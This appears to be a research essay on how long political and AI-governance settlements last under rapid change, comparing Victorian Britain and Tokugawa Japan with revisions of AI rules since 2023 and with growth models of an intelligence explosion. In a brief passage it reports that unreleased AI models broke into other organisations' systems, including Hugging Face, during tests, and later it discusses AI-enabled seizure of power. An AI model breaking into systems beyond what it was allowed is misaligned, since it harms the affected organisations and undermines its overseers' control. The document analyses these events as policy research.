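Britain's rulers made concessions, but they also used force. They suspended habeas corpus, and troops killed protesters at Manchester in 1819. In 1834 the courts sent farm labourers to Australia for swearing a trade-union oath. The Reform Act of 1832 gave many middle-class men the vote, which left the Chartists with fewer allies. Britain's navy also protected it from the invasions that ended many governments on the Continent.

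The settlement failed in Ireland, which the same Parliament governed directly from 1801. Conflict over land, religion and self-government grew until Ireland was close to civil war in 1914, and most of the island left the United Kingdom in 1922. Ireland had industrialised very little outside the north-east, so Parliament lost its authority in one of the parts of the kingdom that technology had changed least.

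### Tokugawa Japan, 1603 to 1868

Japan's settlement followed more than a century of civil war. Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated a coalition of rival lords in 1600 and became shogun, the military ruler in the emperor's name, in 1603. He destroyed the last rival family in 1615. About 260 lords still governed their own domains, and any group of them might have joined forces against him.

His successors made such a rebellion very difficult. From the 1630s, most lords had to spend every other year in Edo, now Tokyo, while their wives and heirs lived there permanently as hostages. The journeys and the second household took up much of each lord's income. Lords also needed permission to marry or repair a castle, and could not build large ships.

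Foreign trade and Christian missions threatened these controls, because they could bring a lord money, weapons and allies that the shogunate did not supervise. In the 1630s the shogunate forbade Japanese people to travel abroad and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the only Europeans it allowed to trade were the Dutch, on a small artificial island at Nagasaki. Trade with China, Korea and the Ryukyu Islands continued under close control.

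The shogunate also controlled firearms but did not abolish them, despite a popular story that Japan gave up the gun. It supervised the main gunsmiths and restricted who could own or carry a gun. Lords kept guns in their armouries, and farmers used them to scare animals away from crops. Japanese armies had fought with guns on a large scale before 1600, but few people wanted better ones during the long peace that followed. Many soldiers still had matchlocks in the 1850s. It is hard to tell how much the controls held technology back and how much the peace did.

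Society changed while the rules stayed fixed. Edo grew to perhaps a million people. Merchants, who ranked low in the official order, became rich, while many samurai lived on fixed stipends and fell into debt. In Greif and Laitin's terms, peace was slowly changing the conditions the settlement depended on. Officials tried several times to restore the old order by cancelling samurai debts or sending peasants back to their villages, with little lasting success.

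In 1853 an American squadron that included two steam warships arrived to demand that Japan open its ports. The shogunate could not fight it and signed a treaty the next year. In 1858 it signed trade treaties with several Western powers, which many samurai found humiliating.

The shogunate then needed the lords' help to defend the coast, but the rules that kept the lords obedient also kept them too poor and badly armed to give it. It lifted the ban on large ships in 1853, and in 1862 it greatly reduced the lords' time in Edo and let their families go home. Two powerful domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, bought modern weapons and formed an alliance in 1866. An expedition to punish Chōshū failed that year, the last shogun gave up his powers in 1867, and the new government's forces defeated his remaining supporters in a civil war of 1868 and 1869. Satsuma and Chōshū had both been on the losing side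 in 1600, and the settlement had contained them for 250 years without removing them.

Outside pressure therefore ended Tokugawa rule mainly by forcing the shogunate to loosen its own controls. The shogunate also had no control over weapons research in Europe and America, which continued while Japanese weapons changed little. A treaty's enforcement system would be vulnerable in the same way to any state or company beyond its reach, however strictly it controlled the signatories.

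### Comparing the cases

These settlements differed greatly in how long they lasted, but much less in temporal leverage, the ratio of the settled path to the juncture.

| Settlement | Founding period | How long it then lasted | Temporal leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weimar Republic | 9 months, 1918–19 | 13.5 years | 18 |
| Ecuador's constitution of 1998 | 8 months, 1997–98 | 10 years | 15 |
| British franchise of 1832 | 15 months, 1831–32 | 35 years | 28 |
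| Tokugawa settlement | 15 years, 1600–15 | 253 years | 17 |

By this measure, the Weimar Republic was as settled as Tokugawa Japan. The figures depend on the date chosen for the end of each founding period. If the Tokugawa founding ran until 1639, when the shogunate expelled the Portuguese, Japan's ratio would fall to about 6. Whichever dates are used, the ratio doesn't distinguish one long settlement from a series of short ones.

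If rapid change had cut the interval between Britain's first two Reform Acts to a tenth, and the bargaining had still taken fifteen months, the leverage (the interval divided by the bargaining time) would have fallen from 28 to 2.8. Voters might have had one election under the new rules before the next reform began. The British record is evidence that a parliament can keep up with industrialisation over several generations, but it is weak evidence that one could keep up with the same amount of change in fifteen years.

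These cases were chosen for how they turned out, so they can't show how often each outcome occurs. A stable country's distinctive features also may not be what made it stable. Korea's Chosŏn dynasty restricted foreign contact too, and lasted about twice as long as the Tokugawa shogunate, without making its provincial elites live in the capital every other year. The hostages may still have mattered in Japan, where regional lords were far more powerful, but a single case is weak evidence that they did.

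France makes a fairer comparison with Britain, because it had access to the same technology during much of the same period. Between 1789 and 1870 it went through three monarchies, two republics and two empires. France industrialised more slowly than Britain, so faster technical change can't explain why it was less stable. War, royal debt and conflict over who should hold power and property explain more of the difference. These factors also mattered at least as much as technology in Germany. Brinks and colleagues attribute Latin American instability mostly to economic shocks and shifting coalitions.

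Technology contributed most clearly to the fall of the Tokugawa shogunate, because foreign powers had weapons that Japan lacked. After American ships arrived in 1853, the shogunate bought warships, hired French officers and began training a modern army, but it still fell about fifteen years later. Industrialisation also changed Britain, but Britain led the world in the new technology, so the change strengthened the British state against its rivals. If one country led an intelligence explosion, its institutions might adapt as Britain's did, while other countries might find themselves in Japan's position in 1853.

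## How often rules for AI have been rewritten since 2023

The governments and companies that wrote the leading AI rules of 2023 and 2024 made their first major changes to them within 13 to 25 months. By comparison, Britain went thirty-five years between its first two Reform Acts. The AI rules are a small, early sample of the institutions people build to control a technology while it keeps improving.

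| Rule | Adopted | First major revision or repeal | Before it took full effect? | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Version 2.0, October 2024; full rewrite (version 3.0), February 2026 | No | Version 3.0 dropped the general pledge to pause | Existing safeguards; narrower pledges to delay |
| US executive order on AI | October 2023 | Repeal, January 2025 | Yes | The whole order lapsed | The federal AI safety institute, later under a new name |
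| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025; another rewrite under way in August 2026 | No | Version 2 let OpenAI relax requirements if a rival did | Tests of whether models cross danger thresholds |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | Digital Omnibus, July 2026 | Yes | High-risk duties start 12 to 16 months later; new bans | Risk tiers, earlier bans, duties on general-purpose models |
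| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Amendments, early 2026 | Yes | Lower fines; no ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Duties to publish safety plans and report incidents |
| White House accord | September 2026 | None so far | – | – | – |

Three of the five revised rules changed before they had taken full effect, so their makers can't have been responding to long experience with them. But unless progress in AI had made the old rule unfit for its purpose, a revision doesn't directly support the claim that technical change reopens choices, because elections, lobbying, competition and cost can also change a rule that still works.

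### Changes that did not need better AI

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. It bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets demanding requirements for "high-risk" systems in areas such as recruitment, credit and policing. Some other systems only have to meet transparency rules, such as telling users they are dealing with AI. The high-risk requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the requirements for AI in products such as lifts and toys from August 2027 to August 2028.

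The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus's formal name, attributes the delay to late preparation. The technical standards telling companies how to comply were not ready, many countries had not set up the authorities to supervise them, and keeping the original deadline would have raised costs. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, gave the same reason when she announced the proposal in November 2025, and denied that the EU was backing down, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity is to just delay most of it* reports that the lawyer Joerg Heidrich thought the original deadline practically impossible to meet.

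All of this could have happened even if AI had stopped improving in 2024. The EU has also postponed rules on subjects that were changing more slowly than AI. It delayed parts of its medical device rules, partly because too few bodies were ready to certify products, and it has twice delayed its law against imports linked to deforestation.

Other accounts put more weight on politics. TRT World cites media reports that American and European technology firms lobbied Brussels to ease the rules, and that Washington also raised concerns. The Decoder lists competitiveness among the stated goals. The Omnibus also moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main requirements and into separate machinery rules. The preamble justifies this as a way to remove overlaps, while AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* attributes it to lobbying by the German chancellor. A wiki is weak evidence,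 and both explanations could be true. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act still demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mostly gave Brussels more time.

The Commission had proposed a more flexible timetable. Borg Bugeja (2026) explains in *Digital Omnibus On AI Proposal* that the duties would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards and other support were ready, or twelve months after for AI in products. December 2027 and August 2028 were the latest possible dates. Lawmakers kept those dates but dropped the link to standards. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension. Fixed dates are easier to plan around, but if the standards are late again, lawmakers will have to either enforce rules that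 companies can't easily follow or amend the Act again.

The delay could have effects long after 2027. A high-risk system put on the market before the new date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly, though this exemption does not cover systems meant for public authorities. Companies therefore gained another sixteen months to launch systems that can stay outside the rules. Old designs could remain on sale for many years if progress slows. If AI keeps improving quickly, the exemption will matter little, because few customers in 2032 will want a design from 2027.

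In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that required federal agencies to write guidance on AI and companies to report on their most powerful models. The Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, arguing that it held back innovation, and Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Agencies had finished many of their tasks by then, but a regulation requiring regular reports from developers was still only a proposal. The order would probably have survived if the Democrats had won, so it was probably revoked because of the election rather than any advance in AI.

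New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which covers the most advanced AI models, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments made the law more like California's, and technology companies had lobbied against the stricter version. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). Because the agreement came before Hochul signed, the amendments look more like the last stage of the original bargaining than a rewrite of a settled law.

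### Competition and the pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy began as a set of if-then commitments. If a model became capable of helping people make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stricter safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic removed this wording in Version 3.0.

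The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still commits the company to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk. If every competitor with such a model can already make that argument, Anthropic will hold back until it matches them. In the most likely situation, where several companies are closely matched and some are careless, Anthropic promises only to consider a pause.

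Anthropic's announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), gives several reasons for the rewrite, including that some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone and that the American government had turned towards competitiveness and away from safety rules. The policy itself adds that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development.

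Anthropic's other reason is technical. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out. The results were ambiguous, and studies of this kind take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Here an institution lags behind the thing it tracks, as in the models of Ashwin and colleagues.

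But the lag doesn't explain why Anthropic dropped the pledge. When Anthropic was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards anyway. It says the uncertainty mainly weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The pledge could still have served its purpose of stopping the company if its safeguards fell behind. Progress in AI made it more likely that Anthropic would have to act on the pledge, and competition made doing so expensive. In the terms of Brinks and colleagues, the cost of obeying the rule rose while the cost of changing it stayed low, since a company can rewrite its own policy.

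In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI analysis, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies, eleven of which had adopted similar frameworks since 2023, will use it as an excuse to weaken their own rules. But they point out that the pledge always had an exception. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second widened the exception to cover any rival about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily get the impression that the commitment was binding, although Anthropic had always been able to revise it. Williams and Freund mildly favour the new version because they think Anthropic should say honestly what it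 will do rather than make a promise it would break.

OpenAI had made a similar change ten months earlier. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it tests models for severe risks, lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Fortune (2025) reports that critics, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, objected to this clause and to the end of compulsory testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had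 greatly shortened its safety reviews.

One careless company can give all the others a reason to relax a rule of this kind. Similarly, Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions were more likely to end when neighbouring countries had recently replaced theirs.

### Where AI did outgrow the rule

Some revisions pass the test. The Omnibus bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. Its preamble refers to "technological and societal developments" since the Act's adoption, including the widespread use of such systems. These developments raised a new question but didn't undermine the earlier bans, so lawmakers could add new ones without reopening the old. The Act already required a regular review of its list of bans.

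Anthropic's rules for testing models became outdated faster. The first version of its policy relied on tests chosen in advance. Version 2.0 replaced them with a general duty to show that a model was far enough from the danger thresholds, because the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. The same version extended the interval between comprehensive assessments, in some cases from three months to six, because the shorter interval left teams too little time to improve their methods. An assessment could still fall due earlier if the effective computing power behind a model grew fourfold. Faster progress in AI therefore doesn't always lead to more frequent checks.

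Anthropic has repeatedly rewritten its threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI research, the one most relevant to an intelligence explosion. It added the threshold in October 2024, split it in two in March 2025, and merged the parts in February 2026. It then changed how it would judge the threshold in April 2026 and again in July. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, to two years' expected progress in one year, and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. For example, if some measure of models' effective scale normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would have to grow 81-fold.

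The July revision dealt with a case that earlier versions had left open, in which AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been but other obstacles slow it down by the same amount. Anthropic decided that this would not count as reaching the threshold, which it says is meant to capture the onset of dramatic self-improvement and "has proven difficult to operationalize". Nobody needed such detail while the threshold was far off, but METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast is close enough to two for the detail to affect whether the company has crossed it. A company also has an obvious motive to redefine a threshold it is about to reach, and readers can't tell from Anthropic's changelog how much that motive mattered.

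OpenAI's latest rewrite is probably the best evidence for the claim. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that in August 2026 the company said it was rewriting its framework as its models approached or crossed thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that internal tests suggested an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "critical" level for cyber capability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though OpenAI said it was not responding to that incident alone.

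A rule becomes obsolete if the response it prescribes no longer fits, or if nothing in it distinguishes a dangerous model from a far more dangerous one. A model reaching a threshold doesn't make the rule obsolete, because thresholds are set in the expectation that models will reach them. OpenAI's explanation suggests that at least part of the framework had become obsolete. This time the company was tightening its practices. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to computing costs.

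Technical change may also have led the federal government to revisit its AI policy. On 29 September 2026, twenty months after he revoked Biden's order, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. That summer, both OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Models lacked the abilities to do this in January 2025, so the government was facing a different problem. But the companies also had reasons to prefer a voluntary accord to a law, and the timing alone can't show whether the new abilities or the companies' preference mattered more.

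The largest completed changes were the repeal of the American order, the EU's delay and the end of Anthropic's general pledge, and none of them happened mainly because rules had become obsolete. When advances in AI clearly had made a rule outdated, rule-makers mostly changed tests, definitions and lists, though OpenAI's rewrite could become the exception.

### What the revisions left alone

In every case, the body that had made the rule, or its successor in office, changed it by an established procedure. The European Parliament and the Council amended the AI Act through the EU's ordinary legislative process. Trump repealed his predecessor's order by issuing his own. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps oversee the company, and the company publishes a record of the changes. People changed everyday rules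 but left the rules for making them almost unchanged.

Much of the AI Act's substance also survived. Its earlier bans have applied since February 2025 and its duties for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The transparency rules started on time in August 2026, apart from a four-month grace period for labelling the output of systems already on sale. Fines for banned practices can still reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Omnibus weakened some duties. For example, companies once had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding. But it also gave the Commission's AI Office sole power to supervise most systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models.

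A rule can survive on paper after losing its most important promise, as Anthropic's policy has. The policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026. The first four revisions took 889 days and the next four took 134, so by a simple count the policy was changing almost seven times as fast. But the recent revisions were mostly clarifications and adjustments, and the one that ended the general pledge came before them. The document has lasted partly because its makers can easily amend it, like the flexible constitutions that Elkins and colleagues studied.

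### How much six rules can show

By October 2026 the six rules in the table had existed for a combined total of about ten years, and one of them had ended. This gives a hazard rate of about 9 per cent a year. Assuming that every rule has the same constant risk of ending, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to about 40 per cent. That range includes the rough figure of 3.6 per cent for national constitutions, as well as rates more than ten times lower or higher. The sample therefore can't show whether AI rules end sooner than constitutions.

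The true uncertainty is greater, because the six cases are not independent. OpenAI published its framework within months of Anthropic's, and Anthropic says the companies' voluntary frameworks helped shape the laws of California and New York. The rules also differ in how hard they are to change. A company can change its policy in a board meeting, while amending the AI Act takes a majority of the European Parliament and enough national governments. Rules that change also attract more attention than rules that don't, so it is easy to choose a sample that exaggerates how often rules are rewritten.

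None of these rules could have shown a long settled path yet, since the oldest is only three years old. The AI Act took about 38 months from proposal to adoption and lasted 25 months before its first amendment. The ratio of the second period to the first, which Capoccia and Kelemen call temporal leverage, is about 0.7. If that amendment ended the path, the founding period was not a critical juncture on their measure. But if the risk tiers are what matters, the path has barely begun. The Omnibus took less than eight months, about a fifth as long as the original Act, which suggests that the EU can move much faster when it wants to, though changing dates is easier than writing a law.

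AI progress since 2023 may have been slow compared with an intelligence explosion. Even at this pace, people reopened AI rules quickly, mostly for the same reasons they have always reopened rules, so faster progress would add to already high turnover. The next informative date is 2 December 2027, when the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems will either take effect or be postponed again.

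## Growth models and forecasts of how long rapid change could last

If rapid change lasted only a few years, governments could get through it with temporary rules and write lasting ones afterwards. If it never ended, they would have to write every treaty expecting it to become obsolete. Nobody has seen an intelligence explosion from start to finish, so estimates of how long one could last rely on physical limits, growth models and trends in AI development.

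### Growth has to stop eventually

Holden Karnofsky calculates in *This Can't Go On* that if the world economy kept growing by 2 per cent a year, in about 8,200 years it would be 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> times its present size. Our galaxy probably contains fewer than 10<sup>70</sup> atoms, and nobody could get beyond it in that time without travelling faster than light. Each atom would therefore have to support several economies as large as today's. Karnofsky can imagine this, but he thinks growth is much more likely to end first.

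The faster the economy grows, the sooner it reaches the same limit. Growth by a factor of 3 × 10<sup>70</sup> takes about 234 doublings at any growth rate. At 30 per cent a year, output doubles every 2.6 years, so reaching the limit takes about 620 years.

Other limits are much closer. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that people produce energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and that solar farms in space could capture over a billion times as much energy as that sunlight provides. The table shows how long growth could continue before reaching each limit if energy use grew as fast as output.

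| Growth rate | All the sunlight that reaches Earth | A billion times as much sunlight | Karnofsky's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | 470 years | 1,500 years | 8,200 years |
| 10% a year | 97 years | 310 years | 1,700 years |
| 30% a year | 35 years | 114 years | 620 years |
| 100% a year | 13 years | 43 years | 234 years |
| Doubling every month | 13 months | 3.6 years | 20 years |

The first two limits are not strict, because output can grow faster than energy use if people use energy more efficiently. Karnofsky wrote *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* to answer readers who objected that creativity could keep improving life without using more materials. But such growth would probably disturb institutions less than growth that produces new weapons and factories.

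Rapid growth therefore almost certainly can't continue forever. That does little to help a government that has to sign a treaty now, because even 35 years is longer than most national constitutions last.

The limits do restrict the total change institutions would have to survive. Suppose an institution has a 99 per cent chance of surviving each doubling of output. It would have an 87 per cent chance of surviving until the economy used all of Earth's sunlight, and a 10 per cent chance of surviving until Karnofsky's limit. These chances are the same whether a doubling takes a month or 35 years, unless faster change makes each doubling harder to survive.

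### A century of technology in ten years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably compress a century of technical progress into a decade, unless states agree to slow it down. The decade would begin soon after AI systems could collectively do as much research as all human researchers. They expect AI to reach that point within twenty years, and think it could do so much sooner.

MacAskill and Moorhouse start with how fast the supply of AI research is growing. The computing power used to train the largest models has been growing 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to about a third each year. Together these make training more than ten times as effective each year. They estimate that the cost of running a model of given ability falls about as fast, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold a year. AI companies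 could therefore run about 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before, even if those researchers got no smarter. The human research workforce grows by about 4 per cent a year.

In the slower, conservative scenario, training runs stop growing, algorithms improve 2.5-fold a year, and the computing power for running models doubles each year. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. (One passage gives ten billion, but the paper's table and the arithmetic both give ten million.) In the aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year, or about a hundred trillion-fold in a decade.

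The next step is to work out how much research a century of progress requires. They use a standard model from economics:

*g* = α*S*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>−β</sup>

Here *g* is the growth rate of technology, *S* is research effort, *A* is the level of technology and α is a constant. The paper sets λ at 0.75, because researchers working at the same time sometimes duplicate each other's work, and β at 2.4, because ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If research effort grows by 4 per cent a year, technology improves by 1.25 per cent a year.

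To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10<sup>1/0.75</sup>, or about 21.5. To keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find, it then has to grow by 40 per cent a year instead of 4, which multiplies it by another 29 over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, research effort is a thousand times greater than this larger requirement.

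Many of the individual estimates could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. If AI research effort grew 2.5-fold a year, half the conservative rate, it would still increase nearly 10,000-fold over the decade.

The form of the equation matters more. In their model, multiplying research effort by ten multiplies the pace of progress by 5.6, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. In a footnote, they consider an alternative suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which each tenfold increase in effort only adds a fixed amount to the pace. A ten million-fold increase then makes progress about 13 times as fast, and they concede that the case "no longer seems clear". Because the pace would reach that level only at the end, the whole decade would bring about 70 years' worth of progress, and less once ideas got harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that economists have tested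 such models only against growth of a few per cent a year, so we can't tell from past data which equation would hold when research effort grows fivefold.

To allow for experiments, MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly assume that more thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories, although it takes more and more thinking. This is plausible where researchers can run simulations or reanalyse old data, but less so for a drug trial that has to follow patients for three years. They reply that the average pace could still rise tenfold if mathematics, computer science and computational biology advanced fast enough.

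But an average is a poor guide to any particular institution. A century of progress in software could make a treaty on cyber weapons obsolete several times over while barely affecting the rules for approving medicines.

### How long AI could keep speeding itself up

The century-in-a-decade estimate doesn't require AI progress to accelerate. Chan and colleagues consider whether it would accelerate after AI systems had fully automated AI research. That depends on *r*, the returns to research effort, which compares how much adding researchers speeds up progress with how much harder new ideas become to find. If *r* is above 1, each improvement in AI software adds enough AI researchers to make the next improvement come sooner. If it is below 1, progress slows.

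Past data on three areas of AI research give central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Using the average values, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling in software quality would take about 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, nine doublings would take 17 months, and AI would then be progressing more than ten times as fast as today.

If the doublings kept getting shorter in this way, an infinite number of them would fit into about 19 months. Chan and colleagues accept that this is impossible and that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical and computational limits. They don't know how much progress is possible before then.

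MacAskill and Moorhouse think that accelerating software progress could make AI training about a million times more effective, on top of the other gains they expect. One reason is that today's language models seem to need very roughly 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain does. The next table combines such estimates with figures from Chan and colleagues.

| Possible improvement in software | Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time needed if each doubling takes 76% as long as the last |
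|---|---|---|
| A thousandfold | 3.7 years | 18 months |
| A millionfold | 7.5 years | 19 months |
| A billionfold | 11 years | 19 months |

If progress keeps accelerating, the distance to the limit hardly affects how long the explosion lasts, because AI covers most of that distance in the last few weeks. In practice, something would probably slow progress before then. A training run can take three months or more, so several doublings could not happen in a week if each required a new run. Companies might avoid this delay by repeatedly improving the same model, but it is unclear how much progress that would allow.

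The estimates of *r* are also uncertain. For two of the three research areas, the 90 per cent interval includes values below 1. The data come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so some of the apparent returns to research may have come from better hardware. But most estimates leave out improvements that companies make after a model's initial training, so they could be too low.

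Forethought, a research organisation, has done much of the work on this question. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill analyse three feedback loops and treat the software loop as the classic case. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if hardware stayed the same. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the chance of this at roughly even.

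### Whether the feedback is strong enough yet

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether AI progress has already reached *self-sustaining acceleration*, meaning it would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In their feedback loop, research improves algorithms, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI adds to research. Progress accelerates by itself if the product of the strengths of these three links is greater than 1.

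They put the strength of the first link at about 1 and that of the second at about 6.5, measuring AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The third must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Studies from around that time found no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that it made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Even if it were accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have made the engineers more than nine times as productive.

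The 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and the return to each point seems to be rising, so the newest models could be closer to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast doesn't establish that the acceleration is self-sustaining, since AI can speed up research while the acceleration still depends on companies buying more chips every year. If it does, rapid change will last only as long as investors are willing to fund those purchases.

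### What could slow it down

Computing power may be the most important limit on AI research itself, because researchers need it to test their ideas. If experiments must get larger as the leading models do, the limited data suggest that software improvements alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is mixed, because researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments.

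Energy limits how much computing power companies can add. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before they reach limits on energy and other resources. At 4.5-fold growth a year, that would take about six years. Money could also run out if AI doesn't raise economic output enough to pay for ever larger data centres.

AI may also speed up only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each of which uses 50 units of computing power. If AI reduces what one of them uses by a factor of a hundred, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Reducing it by a factor of a million would still leave the total just over 50. Cunningham and colleagues think this is likely to cause temporary *growth spurts*, each of which ends when the other process limits further progress. The next begins if AI learns to improve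 that process too. Institutions might then go through several bursts of change with quieter periods between them, and rules written in a quiet period might have time to become established.

Outside computing, even superhuman AI might have to wait for scientific experiments, new supply chains and regulatory approval. These delays don't always make society safer. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses, which spread by themselves, while vaccines have to be manufactured and given to people one at a time. If AI helps design both, a virus can spread long before people are vaccinated against it.

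Politics can also slow rapid change. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period, though they warn that a badly designed limit could let a government hold back every company except its favourite. How long an intelligence explosion lasts therefore depends partly on institutions. If states agreed on such a limit and could enforce it, their other agreements would have more time to settle.

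### A short explosion could change who holds power

An intelligence explosion that stalled after two years could still greatly change who holds power. Chan and colleagues argue that checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else. A four-month lead over rival companies is a modest advantage today, but if AI progressed ten times as fast, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

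People with secret access to the most advanced systems could use them to manipulate key decision-makers. Over a longer period, a government that had automated important state functions would need the cooperation of fewer people to seize or extend power. Cunningham and colleagues worry that political elites could use a temporary increase in their power to capture institutions. If they did, the effects of a brief explosion could last long after AI progress returned to its old pace.

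There is no direct evidence that this would happen, and Chan and colleagues also give reasons why it might not. Rivals might copy new technology quickly. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it could match people at everything else. More capable AI could even improve stability in areas where defence is easier than attack.

### After the last invention

*Technological maturity* is the hypothetical point at which people or AI systems have invented all major technologies. Karnofsky thinks an explosion in economic and scientific progress could lead there. New inventions would then stop disrupting institutions. For example, diplomats could write a military treaty that covers a complete list of weapons, and no unforeseen weapon could make it obsolete.

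The Tokugawa shogunate gives this idea some support. Its settlement lasted while Japanese weapons changed little, and the shogunate fell after foreigners arrived with better ones. No outsider could have that advantage if everyone already had access to the best possible weapons.

But it would be hard to know when technology had matured. Discoveries might become rarer without ever stopping, and no government could prove that its rivals' secret laboratories had nothing left to find. States would also need time to build what they knew how to build, so the balance of power could shift for decades after the last invention as some expanded their industries faster than others.

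Politics, culture and competition would also continue. The Dominican Republic changed its rule on presidential re-election four times between 1994 and 2015, and none of those changes required new technology. People could still convert to new religions, form new alliances or come to hate a treaty their grandparents signed. In Young's model, conventions eventually shift by chance even though nothing around them changes.

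The earlier estimates for constitutions suggest how much difference technological maturity might make. If technical change accounts for a tenth of the ordinary risk that a constitution will end, removing that part of the risk would raise the median life from 19 years to only about 21. If it accounts for half, the median would rise to 38. Neither is close to permanent, so technological maturity doesn't by itself support the claim that a society must eventually enter a stable state.

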